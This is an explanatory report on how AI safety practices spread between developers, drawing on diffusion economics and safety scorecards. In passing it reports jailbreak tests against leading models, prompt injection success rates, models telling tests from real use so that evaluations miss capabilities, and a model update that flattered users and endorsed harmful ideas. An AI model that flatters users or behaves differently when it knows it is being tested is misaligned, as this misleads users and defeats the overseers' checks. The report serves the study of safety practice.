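# Why AI safety techniques spread slowly between developers, and what speeds them

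## What does it mean for a safety technique to spread?

A safety technique is any method or practice in training, testing, deployment or management that lowers the chance of harm from an AI system. In this report, developers are the companies and groups that train general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Most safety techniques begin with one developer or university group. Some take years to reach other developers, and some never do. Economists call this process technology diffusion and have long studied it in farming, industry and pollution control. Their work explains much of the delay in AI.

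In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI measured how much it would cost an attacker to "jailbreak" four leading models, that is, to get past their safeguards and obtain reliable help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) reports that, under identical conditions, the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard for safeguards, built entirely from defences that some developers already ran in their products. Developers with weak safeguards therefore didn't need to wait for a new discovery to improve them. xAI and Google may have lacked these defences, or they may have had them and run them badly.

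### Three kinds of technique

Safety techniques fall roughly into training methods, tests and filters, and organisational or security practices.

Training methods change the model itself. The best-known example is learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns from these comparisons to score answers by how likely people are to prefer them, and the developer adjusts the first model so that its answers score higher. A model trained this way follows instructions better and more often declines dangerous requests. It is also a better product, which gives developers a commercial reason to use the method.

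Tests and filters leave the model as it is and add checks around it. In a dangerous-capability test, a developer examines whether a model could do something harmful, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. A misuse classifier is a separate model that reads users' requests and the main model's answers and blocks the ones that look dangerous. Developers often use test results to decide how much filtering a model gets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, describes a case from 2025. Several companies released new models with additional safeguards after they could not rule out, from their tests, that the models might give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

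Organisational and security practices concern the company and its premises. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments, in which the developer takes a stated step if a model reaches a stated level of capability. According to Bengio and colleagues, Meta's framework rules out release at a "high" level of risk and requires development to stop at a "critical" one. Security practices protect models, code and data from theft or tampering. The main thing to protect is a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters.

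Outsiders can observe some of these techniques much more easily than others. Anyone with an account can probe a filter, as FAR.AI did. Anyone can read a safety framework, though the text does not show whether staff follow it. Outsiders can see almost nothing of how a developer protects its weights until a theft occurs, and developers have good reason not to describe those protections in detail. Any count of which practices have spread is therefore more reliable for filters than for weight security.

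### Invention, knowledge, adoption and diffusion

In 1942 the economist Joseph Schumpeter divided technological change into invention, innovation (the first commercial introduction) and diffusion. *A Tale of Two Market Failures* (Jaffe, Newell and Stavins, 2004), a paper on environmental technology, merges invention with innovation. It treats adoption and diffusion as a single step, in which a new product or process gradually replaces older technology across many firms.

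For AI safety, it helps to distinguish invention, knowledge, adoption and diffusion. Invention is devising a method and showing that it works. Knowledge means that a developer's staff understand the method. Adoption is one developer's decision to use it in earnest, and diffusion is the spread of adoption across developers over time, which economists usually plot as a curve.

A technique can stall at any of these points, and the remedy depends on where. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored developers' safety frameworks, suggests as one interpretation of its results that weak risk governance may be an "adoption problem", because mature practices exist but companies have not taken them up. Weak risk analysis, such as deciding how much risk is tolerable and how to measure it, could be an "innovation problem", because mature methods may not exist yet. If this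 is right, pressure on developers to catch up with one another would improve governance but do little for risk analysis, which needs research first.

Knowing about a technique does not reliably lead a company to adopt it, even when the information is free. The US Department of Energy sends university engineering teams to small and medium-sized companies to carry out free energy audits and recommend ways to save energy. Companies adopt about half of the recommendations. Jaffe and colleagues conclude that imperfect information cannot be the only obstacle, and that companies also apply their own requirements for return on investment.

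People who build AI systems in Europe show a similar pattern. In *We are not Future-ready* (2025), interviewers presented them with 19 techniques for protecting privacy. General awareness was high, but the interviewees thought many of the more advanced techniques were too expensive, too slow or too damaging to what the system could do. Hardly anyone recognised some of the other advanced techniques, so ignorance still accounts for part of the gap. Interviews are weaker evidence of a technique's drawbacks than measurements would be, but practitioners decide whether to try a technique based on what they believe about it.

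Developers may also announce that they have adopted a safety practice without fully carrying it out. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers signed a voluntary commitment to publish safety frameworks, and in 2025, 12 companies published or updated one. Bengio and colleagues caution that the practical effect depends on how well and how fully companies implement their frameworks. Few outsiders have checked compliance, there are no standardised external audits, and a study of earlier voluntary pledges found that companies had kept them unevenly. According to the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), even leading firms with formal frameworks often lack a system for connecting actual incidents to their safety documents. A simple tally would count such a company as an adopter, but its framework is only partly working if an accident does not lead anyone to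 revisit it.

Expense helps explain the gap. A framework takes some staff time to write, but to follow it, a developer may have to run expensive tests, hire security staff and hold back a product while a competitor releases one.

### Public goods, externalities and appropriability

Three terms from economics describe who gains and who pays when a technique spreads.

A public good is something that one party can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can easily be prevented from using. A street lamp is an example, because it lights the pavement for every passer-by and one person's use does not dim it for the next. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, contrasts public goods with ocean fish stocks, which are open to all but shrink as people use them, and with academic journals, which any number of people can read but to which a publisher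 can restrict access. A safety method that a developer has published in full is close to a public good. The same method kept secret is more like a journal, since it would serve every developer equally well but only some have access to it. Whether a method is a public good therefore depends partly on whether its inventor publishes it.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision. The standard example is a factory that pollutes the air. Because the owner pays for labour and steel but not for the dirty air, they have a reason to economise only on the labour and steel. Externalities can also be beneficial, as when a gardener's flowers please the whole street.

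Appropriability is the degree to which whoever creates or uses an innovation can keep the gains from it. If a baker invents a popular loaf, rivals may buy one, work out the recipe and start selling a copy within a month. The baker's customers and rivals both gain, but only the baker paid for the failed batches. Secrecy and patents raise appropriability, but Jaffe and colleagues regard such protection as inherently imperfect. Competition also tends to hold down the price of a new product, so buyers receive part of its value. A successful innovator keeps only a fraction of the benefit to society, sometimes a very small one.

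### Two market failures

A market failure occurs when people and firms, each acting sensibly for themselves, produce too little or too much of something for society as a whole. The slow spread of safety techniques involves two of them, which are easy to confuse because both involve gains that go to someone else.

One problem is that inventors don't capture all the benefits of their research, which is called a failure of appropriability. Suppose a developer spends $30 million on research into a better misuse filter and publishes the result, and four competitors copy it. The inventor has paid for all the research but benefits only from its own use of the filter, so it will tend to do less of this research than would be good for everyone.

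The other is an externality, and it affects users. Suppose the same filter costs each developer $10 million a year to run and prevents, on average, $50 million a year of harm, of which $45 million would have fallen on strangers. (These figures are invented.) Society is $40 million a year better off with the filter, but the developer spends $10 million to gain $5 million, so it will leave the filter off if it considers only its own finances. This happens even when the method is free to copy and everybody knows that it works. Blomquist and colleagues point out more generally that the costs of safety measures are private while many of the benefits are not, and that each company, and each country, can hope to benefit from others' efforts without contributing.

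Appropriability mainly weakens the incentive to invent, and the externality mainly weakens the incentive to adopt, though neither effect is exclusive. Jaffe and colleagues point out that early users of a technology also benefit others, because they generate information about whether it works and how to run it, which later users get without compensating them. A developer can therefore gain by letting a rival adopt a technique first.

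Jaffe and colleagues describe how two market failures combine to hold back green technology. Markets produce too much pollution because polluters don't bear all of its harm. They also produce too little new technology, since some of its benefits go to people other than its developers. These problems reinforce each other when the new technology reduces pollution. A factory that pays nothing for its smoke has little reason to buy a filter, so engineers have little reason to design one.

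Some policies encourage both invention and adoption. If a government charges factories for their emissions, demand for cheap ways to cut emissions goes up. Inventors still capture only part of the return, but the return is larger, so they have more reason to invent. Other policies help invention at the expense of adoption, or the reverse. A patent on a safety method would reward the inventor but make adoption harder, because the inventor could charge competitors or turn them away. A rule that all safety methods must be free to copy would speed adoption but leave inventors with less. Policies that push adoption can also harm later invention. Jaffe and colleagues warn of "lock-in", in which government support entrenches one technology and holds back a superior one, at least for a time.

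For these reasons, economists generally want a separate policy for each failure. An article in the environmental magazine Grist calls this a fundamental principle of economics and cites climate policy studies in which a carbon price combined with support for research was more cost-effective than either alone. The principle is easier to apply to AI than the policies are. A government can price carbon dioxide by the tonne, but nobody has a comparable unit for the risk that a model will help someone build a weapon, so pricing the externality, the most direct remedy, is harder.

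### What counts as slow

New technologies spread gradually in every field, because potential users need time to hear of them, try them, adapt them and become convinced that they are better. Many industrial technologies took decades to reach most of the firms that eventually used them. By that standard, a safety technique that reaches most large developers within two years of its first use has spread fast.

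AI models change much faster than factories do. The evaluation group METR tracks the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) estimates that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks. At that rate, it grows roughly a hundredfold in two years. Danger may not grow in proportion to task length, but a developer that adopts a safeguard two years late has spent those years releasing much more capable models without it.

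A safety technique can also become less effective as models change. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a test may miss dangerous capabilities that it would have caught in an earlier model. A developer that adopts such a test late may get less protection from it than the first users did.

A safety technique can spread too fast. If every developer had settled early on the same test, the whole industry would have missed whatever that test missed. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar dilemma for governments, which can entrench ineffective measures if they act too early and leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence.

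## Which safety practices have spread among AI developers, and which have not?

Nobody keeps a complete record of which developers use which safety techniques. The best substitutes are three scorecards researchers have compiled, mostly from what companies publish. They cover companies' safety frameworks, their general conduct, and their 2023 promises to the US government. Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places in all three, and most other developers score much lower.

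### What developers could copy from each other

The research non-profit SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of 12 developers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. It drew 65 criteria from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, weighted them by importance, and scored each framework from 0% to 100% on every criterion. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere had the lowest, 8%, and the median was 18%.

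The scorers also calculated what a company would score if it matched the highest mark earned by any of the 12 on each criterion. Using the same weights, the result was 54%, three times the median. Every commitment behind that figure was already in some competitor's public document, so a developer could have matched it without inventing anything. The 36 points between the median and 54% therefore measure how far existing practices have failed to spread. A lack of invention could matter only in the other 46 points, which cover practices that no developer had fully committed to.

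Some of those 46 points may also be a diffusion problem, because banking and aviation have long had risk officers, board risk committees and internal audits. Yet only Anthropic's framework describes an executive risk officer in any detail, and seven of the 12 frameworks don't mention internal audit of AI risks. Copying would help most in governance, where the best available practices would score 75%, against a median of 20%. In risk analysis they would score only 39%, against a median of 17%. Developers had little to copy from one another on looking for kinds of risk they had not already listed. Nine of the 12 companies scored zero for commitments to do this, and the other three scored at most 10%.

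The 54% is probably somewhat too high, because picking the highest of 12 marks on every criterion favors marks that were too generous. Also, 16 of the 65 best marks went to companies outside the five that SaferAI counts as leaders (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). G42, a developer in Abu Dhabi, was the only one with a dedicated risk committee of managers, and the chipmaker NVIDIA promised regular safety drills. Companies with less capable models may make such promises more readily because they are less likely to have to act on them. SaferAI had also helped G42 write its framework, which finished third with 24%.

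A low mark can reflect a deliberate choice. Cohere's framework intentionally leaves out the risk that models might copy themselves or act on their own, because the company considers research on it immature. More importantly, the marks cover only written commitments, so a company with careful staff can score badly because its document is short, while another scores well with a long document it ignores. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limits, although its framework committed it to sharing test results.

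### Grades for conduct

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses nine developers on 37 indicators, which go beyond documents to include results on safety benchmarks, the handling of incidents, whistleblower policies and companies' answers to a survey. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then gave grades on the American school scale, where a C is 2.0 and an F is 0. The table compares the results with those in the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), which covered eight of the same companies.

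| Developer | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | not graded | F (0.33) |

Among the lower grades, only Meta's rose towards the top ones, which suggests that safety practices are not generally spreading from the leaders to the rest. The gap between Anthropic's and DeepSeek's scores grew from 1.65 points to 2.19 in about seven months. The three companies with failing grades come from the United States, China and France, so neither nationality nor local regulation alone explains the pattern.

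Part of the decline comes from changes in the index. The institute added two indicators, on major incidents and military use, and both gave reviewers new grounds for criticism. Two experts left the panel and one joined. xAI answered the earlier survey but not this one. Panel members also choose how much weight to give each indicator. The score changes among the top three are too small to be meaningful, but xAI and DeepSeek each fell by more than half a point, which is harder to explain by method alone.

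The grades for risk assessment are the most useful for tracing how safety practices spread, because reviewers judged tests that companies had actually run. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-, and the other four companies failed. Dangerous-capability testing is routine at the top three companies and inconsistent or absent at the others. Even those three had not run human uplift trials on the flagship models under review. These trials compare the progress that volunteers with access to a model make on a dangerous task with that of volunteers without it.

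Several companies could object to their grades in the Future of Life Institute's index. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises developers who let anyone download their models, because those developers' customers decide which safety controls to add. The Axios article, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, also notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Chinese companies work under binding national rules and publish less about their own policies, so the institute gave reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation. The institute acknowledges that it takes companies' official statements as true and often cannot distinguish poor practice from poor disclosure. It does not try to grade the protection of model weights.

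### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. Eight more signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They then searched public evidence up to the end of 2024 for signs that each of the 16 companies met them. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

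Companies did best on content provenance, which means marking AI-made images and sound so that people can tell where they came from. The average score was 92%, but this overstates their performance because half of the companies made no models that produce images or sound, and passed because the commitment did not apply to them. The eight that did make such models averaged about 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. Six of those eight sit on the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry body that maintains a shared labelling standard, so they had a common technical design to adopt and had helped to write it.

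Weight security came last, with an average of 17%. Eleven companies scored zero, and none scored above 67%. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but the average cannot exceed 21% with eleven zeros and a maximum of 67%.) Only Anthropic publicly described a programme for detecting insider threats, meaning staff who might steal or leak a model.

These figures do not measure how well companies guard their weights, because the companies had not promised to publish their security measures. But Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company had published evidence for each security indicator, so the others could probably disclose more without danger. Some signatories, such as Scale AI, mostly did not develop models, so they had few weights to protect.

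For other practices, a lack of public information is stronger evidence that a company has not adopted them. The commitments also included paying outsiders who find and report flaws in the companies' AI systems. Companies averaged 34% on this, and eight were at zero. A reward scheme works only if people know about it, so a company with no public scheme almost certainly has none that matters. By contrast, all 16 companies published descriptions of what their models can do, which also serve as advertising.

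The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The Forum publishes technical guidance and lets members exchange information, which may have helped. But its members are also the biggest developers and the most exposed to public criticism, and the study cannot separate these explanations.

### Five techniques from first publication to wide use

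Learning from human feedback has spread furthest. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the method in June 2017, after training simulated robots and Atari-playing programs on people's comparisons of their behavior. OpenAI then applied it to language models, and in January 2022 it made models trained this way the default for businesses building on its technology. ChatGPT followed in November. Meta used the method for Llama 2, released in July 2023, and Alibaba described using it for its Qwen models that September. By January 2024, Mistral and DeepSeek had both released chat models trained with a variant that needs less computation and learns directly from the comparisons, without a separate scoring model. The method took about four and a half years to get from the first paper to a commercial product, and two more to reach most large developers.

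Llama 2, Qwen and the Mistral and DeepSeek models are all open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the weights. Neither openness nor distance from Silicon Valley kept developers from training with human feedback, most likely because it improves the product. However, a developer can use the method mainly to make a model more helpful and do little to make it refuse dangerous requests. DeepSeek and Mistral had adopted it but did much worse than the other companies on the safety benchmarks in the Summer 2026 index.

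Behaviour specifications have spread more slowly. These documents set out how a developer's models should act, for instance when a user asks for something harmful. In December 2022 Anthropic described how to train a model on written principles, and in May 2023 it published the principles behind its Claude models, which it calls a constitution. OpenAI released the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024 and gave up its copyright in the text in February 2025 so that anyone could reuse it. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer constitution. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models, and the draft ranks human control above finishing a task. According to the magazine THE Journal, Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans to use a revised version to guide its work from 2027.

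It took more than three years for these three companies to publish a specification or a draft of one, although the documents are free to read and imitate. Private specifications are probably much more common, because a developer that pays people to rate a model's answers has to tell them what a good answer looks like. Developers have been slow, however, to let outsiders compare a model's behaviour with its developer's intentions.

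Safety frameworks have spread quickly. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit. In February 2025, Meta published one and xAI released a draft. In their November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies with frameworks, more than twice as many as at the start of the year.

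By June 2026, though, only five of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index had a framework. Of the other four, Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) had promised to publish one when they signed the Seoul commitments, while Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed. SaferAI lists four more signatories that had not published a framework when it made its assessment: 01.AI, MiniMax, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

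Chinese developers could follow the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI wrote. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) dates the framework's second version to 19 July 2026. Developers that release open-weight models can also publish a framework, as Meta did while it was releasing such models. Laws in the European Union and California now require some developers to have a framework, which may lead some of the remaining companies to adopt one.

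The amount of computing that misuse classifiers need can vary widely. OpenAI gave its business customers a simple filter for free in August 2022, and Meta released a downloadable one, Llama Guard, in December 2023. In early 2025 Anthropic described a stronger type, built to stop determined users from getting help with chemical and biological weapons. In its automated tests, these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but they raised the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary users' requests.

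Anthropic began using such classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Bengio and colleagues name OpenAI and Google DeepMind as the other two developers that strengthened their safeguards that year, partly with real-time monitoring. In January 2026 Anthropic announced a new version that needed only about 1% more computing. A company that spends billions on computing has a strong reason to avoid adding nearly a quarter to that bill, but much less reason to avoid adding 1%. Cost is therefore unlikely to explain all of Google's and xAI's weak results in FAR.AI's test of July 2026. Google's result also shows that a company can adopt safeguards and still have them fail.

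Open-weight developers can offer a filter alongside the model, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave it off. They can instead build the protection into the model, but the methods for doing this are immature. According to Bengio and colleagues, researchers have reversed attempts to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge by training it further on fewer than 100 examples. Removing dangerous material from the data before training appears to last better. Safeguards for downloaded models therefore seem to spread slowly partly because good ones have yet to be developed. Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba do not have this excuse for the chat services they run themselves, where a filter works as well as it does for anyone else.

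The history of weight security is the hardest to trace. Companies promised the White House in July 2023 that they would protect unreleased model weights, and Anthropic's first framework set security requirements that September. In May 2024 the research organisation RAND published a guide that describes 38 ways of stealing weights and five levels of protection. The highest level is meant to withstand the most capable states. Google DeepMind's framework now uses RAND's levels. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had tightened its security, partly by limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, so that a thief would need longer to copy the large files.

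On paper, weight security looks fairly strong. In SaferAI's scoring, a company that copied its peers' best commitments would get 74% for protecting models from theft, but only 40% for safeguards against misuse. SaferAI suggests that security teams can borrow established methods from ordinary cybersecurity. Yet weight security came last in the White House study, which looked for evidence of what companies had done. Companies may be keeping their security measures secret, or they may not have carried out their plans. Only outside inspection could settle this, and even the frameworks that go furthest on it, Anthropic's and OpenAI's, scored just 25% for having independent experts verify security.

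Once a company publishes a model's weights, most of this no longer matters for that model. Before release, the company still has weights to protect, and it may not yet know how dangerous the model is.

### Practices that developers dropped

A count of adopters on a single date doesn't show which companies have abandoned a practice. The clearest example is the pledge in early safety frameworks to stop developing or releasing a model if it became dangerous before adequate safeguards were ready. The Future of Life Institute found that by mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled such pledges. Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally in February 2026, in the third version of its framework, and published a long explanation. OpenAI's updated framework allows it to adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do.

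Clauses of this kind can make a retreat from a safety practice spread just as its adoption would. If each company measures its own risk against what competitors have released, one company's lower standard gives the next a reason to lower its own. The developers' counterargument, made by the Frontier Model Forum, is that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage while others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and the public might then gain little from its restraint. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause, but only if companies in several countries stopped together on terms everyone could verify.

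Some developers have also weakened specific parts of their safety frameworks. SaferAI compared successive versions of two frameworks. In February 2025, xAI's draft committed the company to having outside experts attack its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in an emergency. By August, xAI had dropped the commitment to outside testing and said only that it "may notify" the authorities. Google DeepMind's earlier framework gave a doubling of the pace of AI research as an example of a dangerous level of capability, and named the internal councils that would review decisions. The next version removed the number and the councils' names. It also allowed the company to justify a release by arguing that the release would add little to the risk competitors had already created.

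A company can delete part of its safety framework without making people less safe. It may have found that a threshold was badly chosen, or improved its internal procedures while shortening the public text. Google DeepMind's updates also extended its framework to risks it had not covered before, including manipulation of users. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a revision reduces safety, because most companies do not explain their revisions as Anthropic did.

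A developer's scorecard grade can rise even after it publicly withdraws a safety commitment. The panel's grade for Anthropic's safety framework rose from C+ to B- between the two editions of the index, although the company had withdrawn its best-known commitment in the meantime. Reviewers criticised the withdrawal but gave the company credit for detailed definitions and outside reviews, which evidently counted for more.

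Restrictions on military work disappeared in a similar way. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta once prohibited military uses of their models, and all four reversed that policy between 2024 and 2026. xAI and Mistral were also seeking defence contracts.

### Could known methods have prevented recent incidents?

In May 2026, more than 100 researchers, officials and company staff from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. According to the summary of their joint report, existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger reasons to use them. If this is right, the slow spread of safety methods is already causing harm.

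The body of the report makes the more cautious claim that existing methods could "likely" have prevented "some" incidents, rather than "many". The methods it lists are instructions to the model, further training, monitoring, and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The passage does not name the incidents, count them or cite a study of them, so the claim rests on the judgement of a large group of experts, some of whom work for the developers concerned.

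Most commercial developers that keep their weights private train or filter their models to refuse to make sexual images of real people without their consent. These methods work reasonably well and were available to xAI too. But reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticised the company because users had used its Grok model to "undress" people in photographs, including children.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and endorsed harmful ideas, then withdrew it within days. OpenAI later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not included a specific test for this behaviour, although researchers, some of them at Anthropic, had been publishing ways to measure it since 2022.

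Other incidents fit the claim less well, which makes "some" easier to defend than "many". Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators are the most common tools for making AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and no developer has a reliable way to stop people from removing safeguards from a model they have downloaded. Known defences also work poorly against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. According to developers' own figures, attackers given ten attempts succeeded about half the time in 2025.

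## What decides how fast a known method spreads?

OpenAI released its flattering version of GPT-4o more than two years after researchers began publishing ways to measure flattery. Economists have two main explanations for such delays. Both start from the observation that adoption usually follows an S-curve, in which the share of users grows slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Geroski's survey *Models of Technology Diffusion* contrasts epidemic models, in which firms lack information, with what are often called threshold models, in which firms differ in their goals and abilities.

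### Spread by contact

In the epidemic model, a method spreads like an infection. A firm adopts it after learning what it does and how to run it through contact with a firm that already uses it. Adoption is slow at first because most contacts are between two non-users. It is fastest when about half of firms use the method, because contacts between users and non-users are then most common. It slows again as more of the contacts are between firms that already use the method.

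The logistic formula describes this pattern:

P(t) = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

P(t) is the share of firms using the method at time t, and K is the share at which adoption levels off. The number b sets the speed, and a shifts the curve earlier or later. The share grows at a rate of bP(1 − P/K), so growth depends on how many firms already use the method and how many more will eventually adopt it.

A method takes about 4.4/b years to spread from 10% to 90% of its eventual users. This is because the ratio of users to eventual users who have yet to adopt goes from 1 to 9 to 9 to 1, so its natural logarithm, which rises by b each year, goes from about −2.2 to 2.2. Spread takes about 3 years if b is 1.5 and about 15 years if b is 0.3, which is longer than large language models have existed.

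The simplest epidemic model assumes that a lack of information is the only obstacle to adoption. It therefore predicts that once every firm knows what a method does and how to run it, all the eventual users will adopt it almost at once. The model can't explain why a firm that understands a method would decline to use it.

The epidemic model describes AI developers poorly. There are only about a dozen large ones, and news of a published technique can hardly take years to reach them. Yet SaferAI found that most developers were far behind the best commitments in one another's public documents. The model could still apply to learning how to run a technique well, which may take more than reading about it.

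### Spread by thresholds

In the threshold model, each firm adopts a method when its own gain from the method exceeds its own cost. This also produces an S-curve, even if firms never talk to each other. Suppose the cost of a filter falls steadily, and that a few firms would gain a lot from it, most would gain a moderate amount, and a few would gain little. The firms that gain most adopt first, then the large middle group in quick succession, and finally those that gain least. Cabral's *Equilibrium, epidemic and catastrophe* credits the economist Paul David with showing in 1969 how differences among adopters can generate such curves.

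Free information matters much less here. It helps firms that had underestimated their gain, but a firm whose cost exceeds its gain won't adopt the method however much it reads. This fits the free energy audits, where companies turned down about half of the recommendations. It also fits farming in developing countries, where hybrid maize greatly raises average profits but many farmers don't plant it. Suri's *Selection and Comparative Advantage in Technology Adoption* explains this by differences among the farmers. Those with low net returns don't adopt, and neither does the group with the highest gross returns, because its costs are high.

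The threshold and epidemic models both produce an S-curve, so the shape of the curve cannot show which one is right. A sudden change in cost is more informative. In January 2026, for example, Anthropic cut the extra computing for its misuse classifiers to about 1%. The threshold model predicts that a cut like this will lead developers that had held back to adopt the method, while the epidemic model gives no reason to expect a change. Six months later, FAR.AI could still break Google's and xAI's safeguards cheaply. This is only weak evidence against the threshold model, because other developers may not have been able to build a version that needs so little computing by then.

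### Hybrid corn in the United States

*Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957), the classic study of diffusion, fitted logistic curves to the share of corn acreage planted with hybrids in 31 US states. Breeders make hybrid seed by crossing inbred lines, and in the United States it yielded roughly 15 to 20% more than ordinary seed. In the fitted curves, three numbers describe each state's history: a ceiling, a speed and a start date, which is the year planting reached 10% of the ceiling. The last column below applies the 4.4/b rule to these speeds.

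| State | Start | Speed (b) | Ceiling (K) | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 100% | 4.3 |
| Kentucky | 1940 | 0.59 | 90% | 7.4 |
| Tennessee | 1943 | 0.34 | 80% | 12.9 |
| Louisiana | 1945 | 0.45 | 53% | 9.8 |
| Georgia | 1948 | 0.50 | 80% | 8.8 |

Georgia began adopting hybrid corn twelve years after Iowa because suitable seed became available later, not because its farmers were stubborn. A hybrid bred for Iowa would not necessarily grow well in Georgia, so breeders had to develop new ones for each region, and the South had no satisfactory hybrids until the mid-1940s. Seed companies went first where they expected the most profit. The key invention came from Connecticut, but large-scale sales began in the Corn Belt of the Midwest, where farmers planted the most corn. Public research stations also helped by breeding lines that companies could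 use for free.

Profit explained much of the variation in speed as well. A 20% improvement adds more bushels on land that already yields well, and earns more money on a farm with many acres of corn. Griliches found that earlier yields and corn acres per farm accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in speed among states. He argued that profit should matter because people respond faster to a larger incentive and take less time to notice a large difference. The second reason concerns information, so the epidemic and threshold models can both be partly right about the same farmers.

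How far hybrid corn spread also depended on profit. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, reports that planting levelled off at about 30 to 60% in the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas. Yields there were low and erratic, and hybrid seed was profitable only on the better or irrigated land, so more persuasion would not have helped much.

The ceilings are the least reliable part of the study. Griliches chose them by plotting the data on special graph paper and trying different values until the points formed a straight line. In 1957 he put the ceiling at 53% in Louisiana and 60% in Mississippi and South Carolina. By 1960 he expected the South to level off at about 70 to 80%. A ceiling can rise when the product improves or the market changes, so a flat stretch in an adoption curve may be temporary.

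Rural sociologists who had studied the same seed instead explained the order in which farmers adopted it by personality, education, wealth and social setting. Griliches tried adding a measure of living standards to his comparison of states, without success. He accepted that such traits could decide which farmer adopted first, but argued that they tend to cancel out across a state. He also admitted that poor people and poor corn land are usually found together in the United States, which makes it hard to tell the two explanations apart.

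Sociologists reply that a clear advantage isn't enough. *Diffusion of Innovations* (Rogers, 2003), the standard sociological work on the subject, describes a two-year campaign in Los Molinas, a Peruvian village of 200 families, where a health worker persuaded 11 households to boil their drinking water. By local custom, villagers believed that only sick people should drink boiled water. The health worker had also concentrated on women whom their neighbours saw as sickly or as outsiders, and so did not imitate. An economist could correctly answer that the villagers saw little gain in boiling water. But if "gain" depends on whatever people happen to believe, the threshold model can explain any outcome after the fact, and it no longer predicts much.

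The sociologists' factors probably matter more for AI developers than they did for corn farmers. Personal differences can cancel out among the thousands of farmers in a state, but not among a dozen companies, where one chief executive's opinion of a technique may decide whether a twelfth of the companies adopt it. Anthropic and OpenAI lead all three scorecards of safety practice. This could be because of their leaders' beliefs, or because they receive more public attention and so gain more from looking careful.

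### Slow spread or a low ceiling?

A method that spreads slowly can look for years like one that will never spread far. For example, one safety technique might eventually reach every developer, but slowly, with b at 0.3 and a starting share of 10%. Another might spread fast, with b at 1.5 and a starting share of 3%, but only 30% of developers will ever find it worthwhile. After four years, their shares would be almost equal, at 27% and 29%. After ten years, the first would have reached 69%, while the second would have leveled off at 30%.

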